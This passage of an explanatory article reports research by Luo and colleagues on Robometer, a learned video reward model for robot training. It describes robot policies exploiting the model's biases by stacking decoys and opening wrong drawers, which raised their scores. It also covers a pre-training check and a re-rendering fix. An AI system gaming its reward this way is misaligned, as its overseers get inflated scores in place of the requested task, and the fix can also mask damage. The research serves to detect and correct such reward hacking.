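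The researchers wrote down a prediction for each of three arrangements, then trained the policy on Robometer three times in each.

| Arrangement | Predicted change in decoy stacks | Decoy stacks before | Decoy stacks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-red decoy in the second position | Rise | 20% | 69% |
| Target in the second position, near-red decoy in the first | No rise | 18% | 0% |
| Decoy in the second position, either near-red or blue | No rise | 18% | 0% |

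In the last arrangement, Robometer distinguished the blue decoy from the target well enough to outweigh its bias toward the second position, and the policy learned one choice of position for both decoys. Training on the true reward removed the decoy stacks in all three arrangements, so Robometer caused the rise to 69%.

Luo and colleagues recommend routinely running the starting policy, labelling what happened in each attempt and comparing the average scores. This check takes 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. It was right in all nine of their main studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training. But someone has to think of the harmful outcome and label it, and the starting policy has to produce it at least occasionally. The formula also can't predict new behaviour. For the drawer task, it predicted a rise of 7.2 points in wrong-drawer failures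 over all eight Robometer runs, including three repeats, and the measured rise was 10.2 points.

### Putting the other objects back

Two possible fixes to the reward fail. Subtracting the score that an attempt gets when the instruction names the upper drawer ranks wrong-drawer failures above successes, because Robometer is so poor at identifying which drawer an instruction names. The other fix gives no reward if any object the instruction doesn't name has moved. Of the starting policy's 88 successes, 85 had nudged another drawer by more than a millimetre, and training on this rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

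Luo and colleagues' own fix is to edit the video before Robometer scores it. After each simulated attempt, a program re-renders the frames from the saved states, with every object that the instruction does not name back where it started. If the robot opened the upper drawer instead of the middle one, the new video shows the upper drawer in its original position and the middle one still closed, so the robot appears to have achieved nothing. The average score for wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes hardly changed.

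With this reward, drawer success in simulation rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.9 points, similar to the changes with the true reward. On the real robot, these policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the original Robometer policies, and succeeded about as often. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19% to 82% and the decoy stacks disappeared. The improvement came from resetting the objects, since rendering the video again without resetting them did not help.

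The repair can also hide damage. If the robot knocks over a cup while opening the right drawer, the new video shows the cup still standing. The repair requires a simulator that can restore and redraw the scene, which a robot learning entirely in the real world does not have. Luo and colleagues recommend training the reward models themselves on videos in which a robot performs the requested action on another object in the same scene.
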